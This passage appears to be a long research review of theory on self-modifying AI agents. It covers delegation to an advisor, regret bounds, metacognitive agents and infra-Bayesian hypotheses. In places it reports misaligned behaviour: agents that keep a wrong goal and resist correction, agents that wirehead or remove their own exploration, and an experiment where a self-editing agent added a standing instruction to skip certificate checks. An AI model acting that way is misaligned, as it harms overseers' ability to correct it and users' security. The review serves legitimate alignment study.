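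Self-improvement remained a topic in research on metacognitive agents, which run programs to learn about computations and can use the results to improve their own learning. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a later funding proposal by Kosoy, makes these agents one of three main areas of work. According to the proposal, the research would lead to a formal account of recursive self-improvement and could explain how agents deal with traps, which Kosoy had earlier said include the dangers of self-modification.

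## Regret guarantees in place of proofs about successors, 2017 to 2026

If a harmful change to an agent's own program is a trap, then a regret bound that covers environments with traps also limits the harm from self-modification. M₁ needed a new proof for each successor, whereas in Kosoy's approach the designer proves one theorem about the learning algorithm before running it. That theorem covers environments in which some actions rewrite the agent.

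Such a theorem needs an assumption about traps, since no algorithm has low regret in both environments with the heaven and hell buttons. Kosoy assumes that the agent can ask for help.

### Delegating to an advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent on each turn either acts or delegates to an advisor, who acts in its place. After delegating, the agent sees what the advisor did and what state resulted. Kosoy considered environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent knows how much reward each state brings but not which actions lead to which states. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how the advisor behaves in it.

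The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run.
- With probability greater than some number ε, it takes an action that is best in the long run.

Such an advisor can be unskilled. If an agent is choosing between levers and none is a trap, an advisor who pulls levers at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated would therefore be safe but might earn little reward.

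The algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T turns, the agent picks a hypothesis at random by posterior sampling and plans to follow the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, it checks all its remaining hypotheses. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take this action in this state, the agent delegates.
3. After each turn, it updates its probabilities, using the advisor's choice as evidence, and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

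### An example with one fatal self-modification

Suppose an agent's program earns 0.5 per turn, and the agent can install patch A or patch B. One patch raises its earnings to 1 per turn for 100 turns and then expires, after which the agent can install it again. The other permanently changes the agent's goal, so it earns 0 from then on by the original standard. The agent thinks each patch is equally likely to be the good one.

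Without an advisor, an agent that never installs a patch has an average regret of 0.5. An agent that installs A has no regret if A is the good patch and a regret of 1 otherwise. Whatever the agent does, its regrets under the two hypotheses add up to at least 1, as with the heaven and hell buttons.

The example now adds an advisor who never installs the harmful patch. When the agent delegates, the advisor installs the good patch a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves the program alone. Leaving it alone is not a trap, because the agent can still install the good patch later.

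Suppose A is the good patch, but the agent has picked the hypothesis that B is and plans to install B. Under its other hypothesis, the advisor would never install B, so the agent delegates. Three times out of four, the advisor does nothing. This is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the agent learns nothing. Eventually the advisor installs A. This could not have happened if B were the good patch, so the agent discards that hypothesis. When A expires, the agent reinstalls it without delegating.

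This takes four delegations on average. The expected regret is about 0.015 with γ = 0.99 and about 0.0015 with γ = 0.999. The agent has learned to avoid B although nobody ever installed B. This partly solves the problem that an agent can't learn about its own destruction by experiencing it.

### The regret bound

Kosoy proved that, for γ close enough to 1, the algorithm's regret under every hypothesis on the list is less than

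C × Ξ × (1 − γ)^(1/4), where Ξ = [N⁶ × ln N × (1/ε + k) × (t + 1)]^(1/4).

Here N is the number of hypotheses, k is the number of actions, t measures how much harm a non-fatal mistake can do, and C is a constant. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the agent may make about ten times as many delegations.

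The proof first shows that the agent avoids traps. As long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take, and none of those is a trap. The agent mistakenly discards the true hypothesis with probability at most η(N − 1).

The next step limits the number of delegations. When the agent delegates instead of carrying out its plan, some hypothesis with probability at least η implies that the advisor would never take the planned action. The hypothesis behind the plan also has probability at least η, but it implies that the advisor takes that action more than a fraction ε of the time. Because the two hypotheses predict different behavior, observing the advisor's choice reduces the agent's uncertainty, on average, by an amount at least proportional to ηε. The uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most proportional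 to ln N/(ηε).

A similar argument covers the time the agent spends following a wrong hypothesis. If the resulting policy earns less than the best one, the difference in rewards is evidence against the hypothesis. A low threshold η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but it also makes the agent delegate more. The bound comes from letting η shrink like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grow like (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

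The bound gives far less assurance than defenders of proof wanted for a billion modifications. With a thousand hypotheses, Ξ is over 60,000. Ignoring C, the horizon must then exceed 10¹⁹ turns before the bound falls below 1, which is the most an agent can lose anyway. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

### What the advisor has to know

Jessica Taylor asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. Suppose the AI is carrying out a plan to build a nuclear reactor and hands control to an advisor who does not understand reactors. An advisor who acts sensibly when working alone could still do something disastrous halfway through someone else's plan.

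Kosoy suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning and that the diary count as part of the environment. An agent that does only what the advisor might do then has to keep the diary too. The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of reactors, so neither would the agent. Taylor replied that this was essentially a demand for transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning set-up, without a separate technique.

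Kosoy's 2018 plan for self-modification was similar. At first, the AI would only propose changes to itself, and the advisor would decide whether to accept them. With each proposal, the AI would explain in ordinary language why the change was safe and useful. It would choose from explanations that the advisor might have written, which was meant to keep it honest.

This passes the problem of Vingean reflection to the advisor, who has to recognize whether a successor smarter than both the agent and the advisor is a trap. The regret theorem assumes that the advisor can do this but doesn't show how. It also requires that the advisor never be wrong about traps. If the advisor would install the harmful patch one time in a thousand, the algorithm treats installing it as safe, and the agent may do so at any time.

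In 2021, Kosoy proposed a protocol for fallible advisors. The agent considers a few plans that the advisor might follow over the next hour and picks the one it expects the advisor to judge best afterwards. If the advisor has at most a 1% chance of falling into a trap during that hour, choosing among five such plans raises the risk to at most 5%. The agent takes over only when it calculates that the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

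### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world has no short list of hypotheses and rarely meets the same state twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replaced the list with an assumption that a mentor's action that is right in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some number L. The agent asks for help when its situation is unlike those in which it has had help before.

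Plaut and colleagues measured the chance of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe. That chance can be tiny even if the average risk per turn goes to zero as runs get longer. For example, if the risk per turn is 1 divided by the square root of the number of turns in the run, it is 1% in a run of 10,000 turns. The chance of surviving all of them is then practically nil, and it is even lower in longer runs.

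They first show that, in general, an agent that asks for help on only a vanishing share of turns can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of turns on which it asks for help goes to zero.

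Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this from survival to reward. Their agent faces infinitely many possible states and never gets a reset. Its average regret and the share of turns on which it needs help both go to zero, but the paper measures regret against the mentor rather than the best policy. Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor by picking out the best of the actions the advisor occasionally takes.

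The 2025 bound also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes n numbers, total regret over T turns can grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Cutting the average regret to a tenth then takes a run 10,000 times as long when n = 1, which matches Kosoy's rate, and 10²² times as long when n = 10.

The similarity assumption is especially demanding for self-modification, because changing one character of a program can change everything it does. The agent would have to compare patches by their effects, which it doesn't know. Plaut acknowledges in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that the algorithm needs exact distances between situations, and calls this unrealistic.

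Plaut also describes a 2026 result with Liaw for an agent that has no mentor. On each turn, this agent either follows a policy it learned in training or abstains, which always earns 0. It tries the policy only in situations close to those it was trained on, and widens that region for longer runs. Its average regret goes to zero if rewards change gradually from one situation to the next. But the result also assumes that situations arrive independently of one another, so a bad choice can do great harm on one turn without affecting later turns, whereas a corrupted goal would affect them.

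### All the possible versions of an agent as players in a game

Kosoy's other suggestion from 2018 was a game played by an agent's possible versions. The state of the game includes which version is running, and installing a successor is a move like any other.

Suppose version 1 of an agent can keep working, install a faster version 2 with the same goal, or install a version 3 with a different goal. Once version 3 is in control, it pursues its own goal and has no reason to hand control back. If every change of goal counts as a trap, version 3 is no longer treated as a player. Installing it leads to a state with a fixed, low value, and the remaining players have the same goal.

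If those players knew the rules and could calculate perfectly, this would be an ordinary planning problem. With discounted rewards and a shared goal, a set of policies is optimal if no version can improve the outcome from any state by changing a single move. But real versions are still learning the rules, and some can calculate more than others. Kosoy noted that a guarantee for such games would also apply to self-modification, but did not prove one.

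Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already proved that the consequences of self-modification for perfectly rational agents depend on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, every action includes both something the agent does in the world and the policy that will choose its next action.

| Type of agent | Goal by which it judges the future | Who it assumes will choose its later actions | Result |
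|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have by then | Its present policy | It gives itself a goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Whichever policy will be in control by then | Its successors act optimally by the original goal |

For example, a chess program might find a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that is always at its maximum. A hedonistic agent would make the change, but a realistic agent would not, because its successor would stop trying to win.

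The proof for realistic agents is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal agent installs a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so installing this successor has lower expected utility than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent would therefore not have installed it.

The agent doesn't reason in a formal proof system, so it faces no Löbian obstacle. But it also doesn't need Vingean reflection, because it knows what every modification does and can evaluate every successor exactly. Everitt and colleagues themselves call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological".

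They also list cases in which preserving the original goal is undesirable. If the designers specified the wrong goal, a realistic agent resists correction. It may also remove its own exploration if exploring lowers its expected utility. Kosoy's algorithm explores by acting on randomly chosen hypotheses, and its regret bound depends on this exploration. If the agent could edit itself to raise its expected reward, it might stop exploring this way.

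### Small errors that grow

Real agents are not perfect players. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, used the same model but let the agent choose slightly badly. At the start, its expected total of discounted utility is within ε of the best possible. They showed that by turn t, the expected loss from then on can reach

ε / γ^(t−1),

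up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which point the agent loses everything it could still gain.

Viewed from the first turn, a loss at turn t is multiplied by γ^(t−1). An agent that tolerates an error of ε today can therefore install a successor that will do much more damage later. With γ = 0.99, the most an agent can get is 100. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss grows to 1 after about 229 turns, to 10 after 458, and to all 100 after 687.

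Other kinds of error don't grow in this way. If an agent optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal, has slightly wrong beliefs, or values early rewards too much, its successors go on optimizing by the same slightly wrong standard. For instance, if its utility function is off by at most ε per turn, its loss never exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ).

Tětek and colleagues studied the worst case, in which the agent can make any modification at any time and no human corrects it. They did not argue that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly.

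Still, the result shows a weakness of regret bounds, because regret also discounts later losses. With γ = 0.99, everything after about turn 460 makes up only 1% of the total value, so an agent could lose everything from then on and still have an average regret of 0.01. A γ closer to 1 postpones that point but does not remove it, and the settings of Kosoy's algorithm depend on the designer's choice of γ. This is a milder version of the problem with T₇, where the designers had to fix the number of rewrites in advance.

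### A gate for proposed improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) considers a set-up closer to current practice, in which an AI proposes updates to itself and an automated gate, such as a set of tests or another AI, accepts or rejects them. The gate must always reach a decision, but the true quality of an update may depend on how a program behaves over unlimited time.

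They proved that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. The proposed update runs the gate on the update's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so the gate either accepts an update that is not an improvement or rejects one that is. The same problem affects randomized gates that may be wrong up to a third of the time.

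The theorem rules out gates that accept every good update and reject every bad one. A gate can still be safe, since one that rejects everything never lets through a bad update. Regret bounds are weaker guarantees, because they cover only a limited class of environments and allow the agent to miss some improvements. The troublesome update works like a predictor in a Newcomb-like problem, because it is good only as long as this particular gate rejects it. A different gate could accept it and benefit.

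The guarantees return if the gate has a finite list of proposals and runs each for a limited time. The gate can then find a proposal that improves the score on this limited test whenever one exists. But Moser and colleagues also constructed a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true score.

### Who has the guarantee

| Approach | Who has the guarantee | What the agent does | What the guarantee relies on |
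|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ and the Gödel machine | The agent, separately for each successor or rewrite | Looks for a proof | The agent's proof system is sound |
| Everitt and colleagues | The designer | Evaluates every successor exactly | The agent knows what each modification does |
| Kosoy's delegation | The designer | Acts on probabilities or delegates | The advisor never enters a trap |
| Plaut and colleagues | The designer | Asks for help in unfamiliar situations | Similar situations call for similar actions |
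| Moser and colleagues' limited gate | The designer | Submits each update to a test | The test agrees with the true score |

A designer can have a guarantee about an agent without the agent understanding it. But the agent could check the designer's proof and use it as a reason to build a copy of itself. Löb's theorem would not prevent this, because the regret bound doesn't depend on anything the copy proves. The agent would still need evidence that the bound's assumptions hold where the copy will operate.

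The designer's theorem applies to the original algorithm. If the agent replaces that algorithm, someone has to prove a new theorem or judge the replacement in another way. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that changing how a system improves itself may invalidate earlier checks.

Roesner and Kohno experimented on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent edits both another agent and its own editing procedure. Some tasks in a tampered benchmark used self-signed security certificates, and the editing agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. In a long chain of successors, uncorrected mistakes like this one matter most.

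### Byrnes's objection

A guarantee that only the designer needs is still useless if the designer can't prove it for a capable AI. Steven Byrnes doubts that regret bounds for such an AI could look like the ones Kosoy proves. If disabling its own off switch would earn an AI a low score, a good enough regret bound implies that the AI won't do it. Byrnes finds it suspiciously easy to get this result from a proof that need not mention off switches at all.

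If algorithms of a certain kind tend to develop goals that differ from the objective their designers gave them, a low-regret theorem could hold only for those with some feature that prevents this, and the proof would have to show why the feature works. Byrnes expects capable AI to be of this kind. To invent new concepts, an AI has to choose what to think about and learn which thoughts are useful, and in Byrnes's view this process can acquire goals. An algorithm that only updates probabilities on a list of hypotheses has no such process, but Byrnes expects it to stay far below human ability.

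Kosoy replied that an algorithm must have vanishing average regret relative to some natural prior to count as a reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm. Kosoy thought this included the algorithms that train deep neural networks, although nobody could yet describe the right prior or how fast the regret falls. Kosoy pointed to early results on what three-layer networks can learn.

The 2018 agenda had already used ordinary delegation to deal with one failure. Suppose a distant superintelligence runs simulations of Earth, so that an AI can't tell whether it is in one. At a critical moment, the simulation will depart from the real Earth in a way that makes a harmful action look best. An AI that uses delegation will delegate because its two hypotheses disagree about what the advisor would do. It then sees the advisor act as a person on Earth would, and discards the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy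 conceded that this could fail if the AI thought the simulation overwhelmingly more likely from the start.

This is a good answer for failures caused by a false hypothesis about the world. Byrnes is worried about the process that generates the hypotheses, and delegation does not check that process. Kosoy's claim about deep learning could meet the objection, but only once someone finds the prior and the rate. Until then, the claim is compatible with any amount of regret at the γ an actual AI uses, including the regret from a fatal self-modification.

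## Whether a learner also needs logic: the debate from 2019

A regret bound concerns only the reward an agent gets, regardless of how the agent reasons. In 2019 Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked whether a theory built on such bounds leaves out the logic that any sufficiently advanced agent uses. Kosoy argued that it doesn't, on the grounds that a hypothesis only has to predict what the agent observes and so doesn't need internal propositions with their own logic.

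Demski replied that the same reasoning would make prediction unnecessary too. An agent that wants only reward could keep a stock of strategies, record what each one earns and favor the best, without predicting anything. If prediction helps, a strategy can do it internally. A regret bound therefore seems to give no reason to build prediction into an agent, although an agent can plainly learn a lot by watching before it acts. Demski explained that prediction is a useful proxy. Predicting is a different task from earning reward, but it provides plenty of feedback, and whatever predicts well tends to choose good actions. Logic might be another such proxy. An agent that set itself mathematical puzzles could train its reasoning even when it got no feedback from the world.

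### Getting it right on the first try

Demski's example was chess. Once an agent understands the rules, thinking time should limit its play, not the number of games it has lost. A bound that counts only turns of interaction with the world does not explain this. Taylor had made a similar complaint using the example of nuclear war, which people avoid by thinking about it rather than by learning from experience.

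Demski did not expect a learner to succeed at every first attempt, since it might start with a bad prior. Demski suggested that "in logical time, all games are iterated games", meaning that an agent can practise many times before it first faces a real situation, by working through similar situations as mathematical problems.

This raises the question of who decides which situations are similar. Demski adopted Jack Gallagher's condition that a theorist may judge an agent on a whole sequence of related problems, but the agent must not be told what the sequence is. Demski's averaging decision theory broke this condition, because it follows the strategy with the best average result over a given training sequence. It can handle a version of counterfactual mugging in which a mathematical fact replaces the coin, because the agent can learn from the sequence how often the predictor pays. But the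 human trainers have to do the hard part, which is choosing a good sequence.

Kosoy first objected that there are no "learning-theoretic agents", only agents with good or bad learning-theoretic properties, and that if a theorem shows that no algorithm can do something, adding logic to the algorithm will not help. Kosoy also thought that prediction has a role in regret bounds. The definition of a regret bound does not mention prediction, but the algorithms Kosoy uses to prove these bounds rely on posterior sampling, which needs hypotheses that make predictions. Kosoy knew of no similar argument that an agent seeking reward needs logic, and wanted Demski to specify what an agent would gain by making up puzzles.

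Kosoy and Demski disagreed less about chess than it first appeared. Kosoy pointed out that an agent needs some training to discover the rules. Demski agreed, but noted that this training might consist of indirect information and include no games.

### Tries that cost only computing time

Kosoy then offered a way to get Demski's extra attempts without formal logic. In this proposal, a learning agent has access to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time. The agent's hypotheses can refer to programs. For instance, one hypothesis might be that some part of the world behaves as a certain program does. The agent starts by assuming that a program gives consistent answers, and learns the rest by running programs. Kosoy called this Turing reinforcement learning, after the universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.

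A chess endgame with a few pieces left shows how it would work. A short program can find the best move by searching every continuation. An agent that has learned the rules of chess already knows this program, but the program is too slow to use during a game. A long list of quick rules might pick the same moves, but learning it from play alone would take many games, because there are so many possible lists. When it isn't playing, the agent can run the slow program on thousands of positions and look for quick rules that agree with it. It can then play the endgame well the first time it reaches one.

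Kosoy turned this into a proposed guarantee. Suppose the true hypothesis combines a physical hypothesis H ("these are the rules") with a mathematical hypothesis M ("the quick rules agree with the search"). The agent should learn to exploit the combination given enough observations for the complexity of H and enough program runs for the complexity of M. Under an ordinary regret bound, the agent would need enough observations of the world for the complexity of both.

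Running programs can also replace proofs when agents read each other's code. Kosoy described a game in which two programs receive each other's code and run side by side, and each always has a current answer. At every step there is a small chance that the game stops and the current answers count. One program starts with "cooperate", simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's latest answer. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, suppose the game has a 1% chance of stopping at each step and the simulation needs ten steps to reveal a defection. A constant defector gets 3 points if the game stops within those ten steps, which happens about 10% of the time, and 1 point otherwise. Its average is about 1.2 points, compared with 2 for a second copy of the cooperating program. If the chance of stopping is small enough and both players use this program, neither gains by switching to another.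 FairBot reaches the same cooperation with proofs, through Löb's theorem.

### A program that shows which button is safe

The heaven and hell buttons become learnable if a computation determines which one is good. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 1, button A leads to heaven and button B to hell, and if it outputs 0, the buttons are swapped. The agent knows the program's code and how its output controls the buttons, but has not run it. The agent assigns probability 0.6 to the output 0. Running the program takes ten turns, during which the agent earns no reward.

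If the agent presses B at once, it expects 0.6, and its regret is 1 if the output is 1. If it runs the program first, it always reaches heaven ten turns late. With γ = 0.99, this is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so the regret is about 0.10 whatever the output. With γ = 0.999, it is about 0.01. Average regret now vanishes for either output as γ approaches 1, which was impossible when the agent could find out only by pressing. With γ = 0.99, running the program is better than pressing B immediately only if it takes 50 turns or fewer.

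The computer helps only with what the agent could in principle have worked out. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that someone has crossed the wires, so that each output means the opposite. Running the program then raises the agent's expected reward from 0.56 to about 0.72. The remaining uncertainty is about the wiring, a physical fact that no program the agent can run will show, and pressing a button to find out is still a trap.

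### Metacognitive agents

By 2023 Kosoy had renamed these designs metacognitive agents, because "reinforcement learning" suggested an environment without traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives such an agent two interfaces, an external one for actions and observations, and an internal one for running programs and seeing their outputs.

In the simplest version, let Γ be the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs. Only one assignment is correct, and many of the others are mathematically impossible, but the agent does not know which is which. It has a probability distribution θ over Γ and, for each assignment y, an environment e_y that describes how the world would behave if y were correct. The probability of a history h under a given policy is then

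P(h) = Σ θ(y) × P(h in e_y),

where the sum runs over the assignments y in Γ. (If there are infinitely many, an integral replaces the sum.) In the button example, Γ has two members, one for each output. Each program run rules out the assignments that disagree with its result, and this changes the agent's beliefs about the world as well. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, join the two kinds of belief more tightly. Their hypotheses cover computations and physical states together, and a construction called the bridge transform works out from such a hypothesis which programs the physical universe runs.

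*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also considers a metacognitive agent, which puts all its beliefs about the world inside a program that simulates its whole prior. Which plan has the highest expected reward then becomes a question about computations. Finding the best plan under a prior is still NP-hard in general when there are traps, but the agent can look for patterns that make its own problem easier. For example, it might discover by running simulations that a simple rule picks out actions that never cause a long-term loss, and then explore freely among those actions.

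In the simplest form of this scheme, the agent does all its simulation before it acts. A more realistic agent would keep simulating as it gathers evidence. Kosoy calls its guarantee opportunistic, meaning that if the agent's beliefs about the world at some point contain a useful pattern of this sort, the agent exploits it. This gives only limited protection against physical traps, since nothing ensures that a useful pattern will appear in time.

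The regret bound also needs a suitable standard of comparison. For the buttons, with γ = 0.99 and a probability of 0.6 that B is good, there are three candidates:

| The agent competes with the best policy that | Value if the run takes 10 turns | Value if it takes 1,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| cannot use the computer | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| has to run a program to learn its output | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| knows every program's output in advance | 1 | 1 |

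Kosoy measures regret against policies that, like the agent, have to run programs to learn their outputs. A policy that cannot use the computer would be too easy to match, because matching it would not show that the agent gains anything from computation. A policy that already knows every program's output is usually impossible to match, and requiring the agent to match it leads back to agents like AIXI.

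This assumes that running a program does no lasting harm, which Kosoy treats as a reasonable approximation for most programs. The assumption is least safe for the programs that matter most to tiling, because a program that is a capable agent might do damage while being tested. To limit this danger, Kosoy's later notes split the agent into three parts. A Learner sends computations to a Simulator and uses the results to write a program, which a Controller then runs in the world. The Learner and Simulator receive no outside observations during training, so Kosoy thinks it unlikely that any program running in them could learn how to attack the outside world.

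### The case against logical induction

Logical inductors also learn about computations, through a market in mathematical sentences. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* criticizes them on four counts:

- Their guarantee concerns beliefs, not reward.
- It holds in the limit, without useful rates. A logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy calls "astronomically inefficient", whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.
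- The theory takes no account of computing cost.
- An inductor does not use what it has learned to improve its own learning.

The point about reward matters most for successors. Appel's tiling theorem needs a lot of extra machinery to get from an inductor's beliefs to its actions, and it still gives no rates because the inductor's own guarantees have none.

Demski had a different use for logical induction. People can estimate how likely an unproved mathematical statement is to be true, and the logical induction criterion was the first account that helped Demski understand what it means to do this well. The criterion led to an infeasible algorithm, but Demski took this to show only that people must make their estimates some other way. Kosoy also gave logical induction some credit, for encouraging a move from complete Bayesian models to incomplete ones, but did not think logic was the important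 part.

In a later exchange, Kosoy and Demski argued over whether an agent's beliefs can reasonably change without new evidence, as when someone sleeps on a question and wakes up with a firmer opinion. Kosoy answered that a metacognitive agent seems to change its beliefs this way to anyone who sees only its beliefs about the world, because its new evidence came from computations. Demski accepted this description but wanted a general account of which changes are reasonable that didn't require specifying where the evidence came from.

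Demski also argued informally that an agent built on a logical inductor should eventually press the button in the procrastination paradox. The agent would keep waiting only if it thought the button more likely to be pressed eventually if it waited today than if it pressed today. The probability given pressing approaches 1. But if the agent never pressed the button, the inductor should keep some probability above zero on "the button never gets pressed", so the probability given waiting should stay below 1. Pressing should therefore look better at some point. Kosoy asked for a rigorous theorem and doubted that a sensible theory has to allow goals of the form "at some time, however late".

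Demski conceded that an agent without built-in logic might not be defective, and could not name a decision problem on which such an agent would do badly. But Demski argued that a very capable agent would be reasoning logically somewhere inside, and that a guarantee about its reward would not explain how. Kosoy has the stronger argument on whether a learner needs a separate logical component. Demski's question about how good reasoning works remains open, and it matters to anyone who wants to know why a guarantee holds for a particular agent.

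### Theorems and plans

Most of the proved results that metacognitive agents can use come from older research on automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and propose complete descriptions, receiving for each wrong description an input on which it fails. The number of runs and proposals is polynomial in the number of states. A metacognitive agent can do the runs directly. It has nobody to supply counterexamples, but if its task is to predict the outputs of programs, every wrong prediction is a counterexample, so the same theorems limit how many mistakes it makes.

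Getting from there to good decisions is an open problem. Kosoy would like to use such questions to plan under a prior that contains traps, and to learn automata that have a short description but a huge number of states. Learning such automata would require the number of questions to depend on the length of the description.

Self-improvement has been defined, but no theorem shows that any feasible agent meets the definition. Suppose that what an agent has learned about computations implies that some further hypotheses are more likely than others. Kosoy calls the agent recursively metalearning if it has a good regret bound and can also learn to use that implied prior in its later learning, with complexity not much greater than that of the original discovery. This improvement takes place inside one learning algorithm and does not require the agent to approve a successor with a different design.

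Kosoy has also tried to formulate the idea that there is always more mathematical structure to discover. The conjecture is that for every true hypothesis about computations, there is a more informative true one that the agent could not reach just by memorizing finitely many more outputs. Kosoy thinks this is very probable but has not proved it. If it is true, an agent could always learn more by running programs.

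As of 2026, a regret bound for a complete metacognitive agent is still a goal. This is hard partly because no computer program can produce the correct assignment of outputs to all programs, so no hypothesis the agent can work with fully describes what programs output. The agent's problem is therefore non-realizable even in a world simple enough to model exactly, and the agent has to learn from incomplete hypotheses.

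## Non-realizability and infra-Bayesian hypotheses in place of Vingean reflection, from 2020

An agent cannot fully describe the outputs of all programs, a successor smarter than itself, a rival of equal ability, or any world that contains such a successor or rival. Kosoy treats these cases as one problem. Kosoy told Filan, the host of AXRP, that reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself and its own improvement, can count as a special case of non-realizability.

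1. Each of an agent's hypotheses needs less computing power than the agent itself.
2. A smarter successor needs at least as much computing power as the agent.
3. So none of the agent's hypotheses describes exactly what the successor will do.
4. The successor is part of the environment, so the true environment is missing from the agent's hypotheses, and guarantees that assume its presence do not apply.

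The same steps apply to a predictor that simulates the agent.

The argument captures one part of Vingean reflection well. The Vingean principle requires an agent to reason about a successor without predicting its particular actions, and step 3 explains why the agent can't predict them. A theory of non-realizable learning has to work in this situation, where the agent may know general facts about what it faces but not the details.

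The reduction covers the successor's unpredictability but leaves out its goals and the reasons for trusting it. A hurricane is also too complex for most agents to simulate, but it has no reasoning to trust. M₁ was meant to approve M₂ because M₂ had the goal G and acted only on proofs that G would follow. Step 4 uses neither fact and treats the successor as one more complicated object in the environment, whose goal matters only through its effect on the agent's reward. The agent must either learn about that effect from experience, which is dangerous if a bad successor is a trap, or start with a suitable hypothesis about it.

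### Incomplete models

Kosoy first worked out an answer for agents that only predict, in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. It fixes some features of the sequence and leaves the rest open. For example, the bits might come in pairs, with the second bit of each pair repeating the first. The first bits can come from a process of any complexity, but a good forecaster should still learn to predict the second bits.

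Kosoy proved that this is possible in general. For any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. There may be several such models. In the example, the forecaster comes to assign probability close to 1 to the bits matching in the next pair, and likewise in a pair any fixed number of places ahead.

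The proof adapts the market from logical induction. For each model, some traders are sure to profit if the model is true and the forecasts keep departing from it. Because no trader can win an unlimited amount, the forecasts have to approach every true model. The proof works even if an adversary picks the observations after seeing the forecasts.

But a forecaster does not choose actions. In 2020 Appel tried to write a short summary of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models and found that the details didn't work. Kosoy then found a more general structure that included the earlier ideas as special cases. After five months of joint work, the two published *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, with Appel posting as Diffractor.

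### Credal sets and Murphy

The simplest objects in the theory are credal sets, which statisticians and economists had long used. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. For a single coin toss, it is an interval of probabilities of heads, such as 0.3 to 0.45. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. An agent that considers two distributions possible, and has no view on which is more likely, should also consider their weighted averages possible.

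Suppose an agent knows only that an urn holds 100 balls and that at most 25 of them are red. The probability of drawing a red ball is then between 0 and 0.25. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, to distinguish it from uncertainty that an agent can express as a single probability.

The agent can't calculate one expected reward from a credal set, so it uses the lowest. For a credal set Ψ and a reward f,

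E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f].

If someone offers the agent a $1 bet at even odds that the ball will be black, its worst-case expected gain is 50 cents, so it accepts. If the urn could contain any mixture of colors, a bet on either color has a worst-case expected gain of minus $1, so the agent prefers not to bet.

Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for the imagined opponent who picks the worst case. Murphy knows the agent's whole policy but must stay within the credal set. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy describes the same idea as a game in which the agent picks a lever and an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes from a set attached to that lever. The agent learns over many rounds what the adversary can do.

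Filan asked why a Bayesian could not average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that an average always makes definite predictions, even about things the agent has no information about. An agent that knows nothing about a sequence of bits and gives equal weight to all sequences believes that every bit is an independent fair coin toss. It will pay nearly 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next bit is 1, even after a thousand such tickets have lost in a row. An agent with a richer prior would notice that pattern, but it would still give probability 1 to the world being simple enough for one of its hypotheses to describe.

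### Regret and learnability

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis H allows a set of environments, and Murphy picks one of them. The value of a policy π under H is

V(π, H, γ) = min over e in H of V(π, e, γ),

and its infra-Bayesian regret is

Reg(π, H, γ) = max over π′ of V(π′, H, γ) − V(π, H, γ).

The regret is the difference between the worst case of the policy with the best guarantee under H and the worst case of the agent's own policy. If H contains only one environment, Murphy has no choice to make, and both formulas reduce to the ordinary ones.

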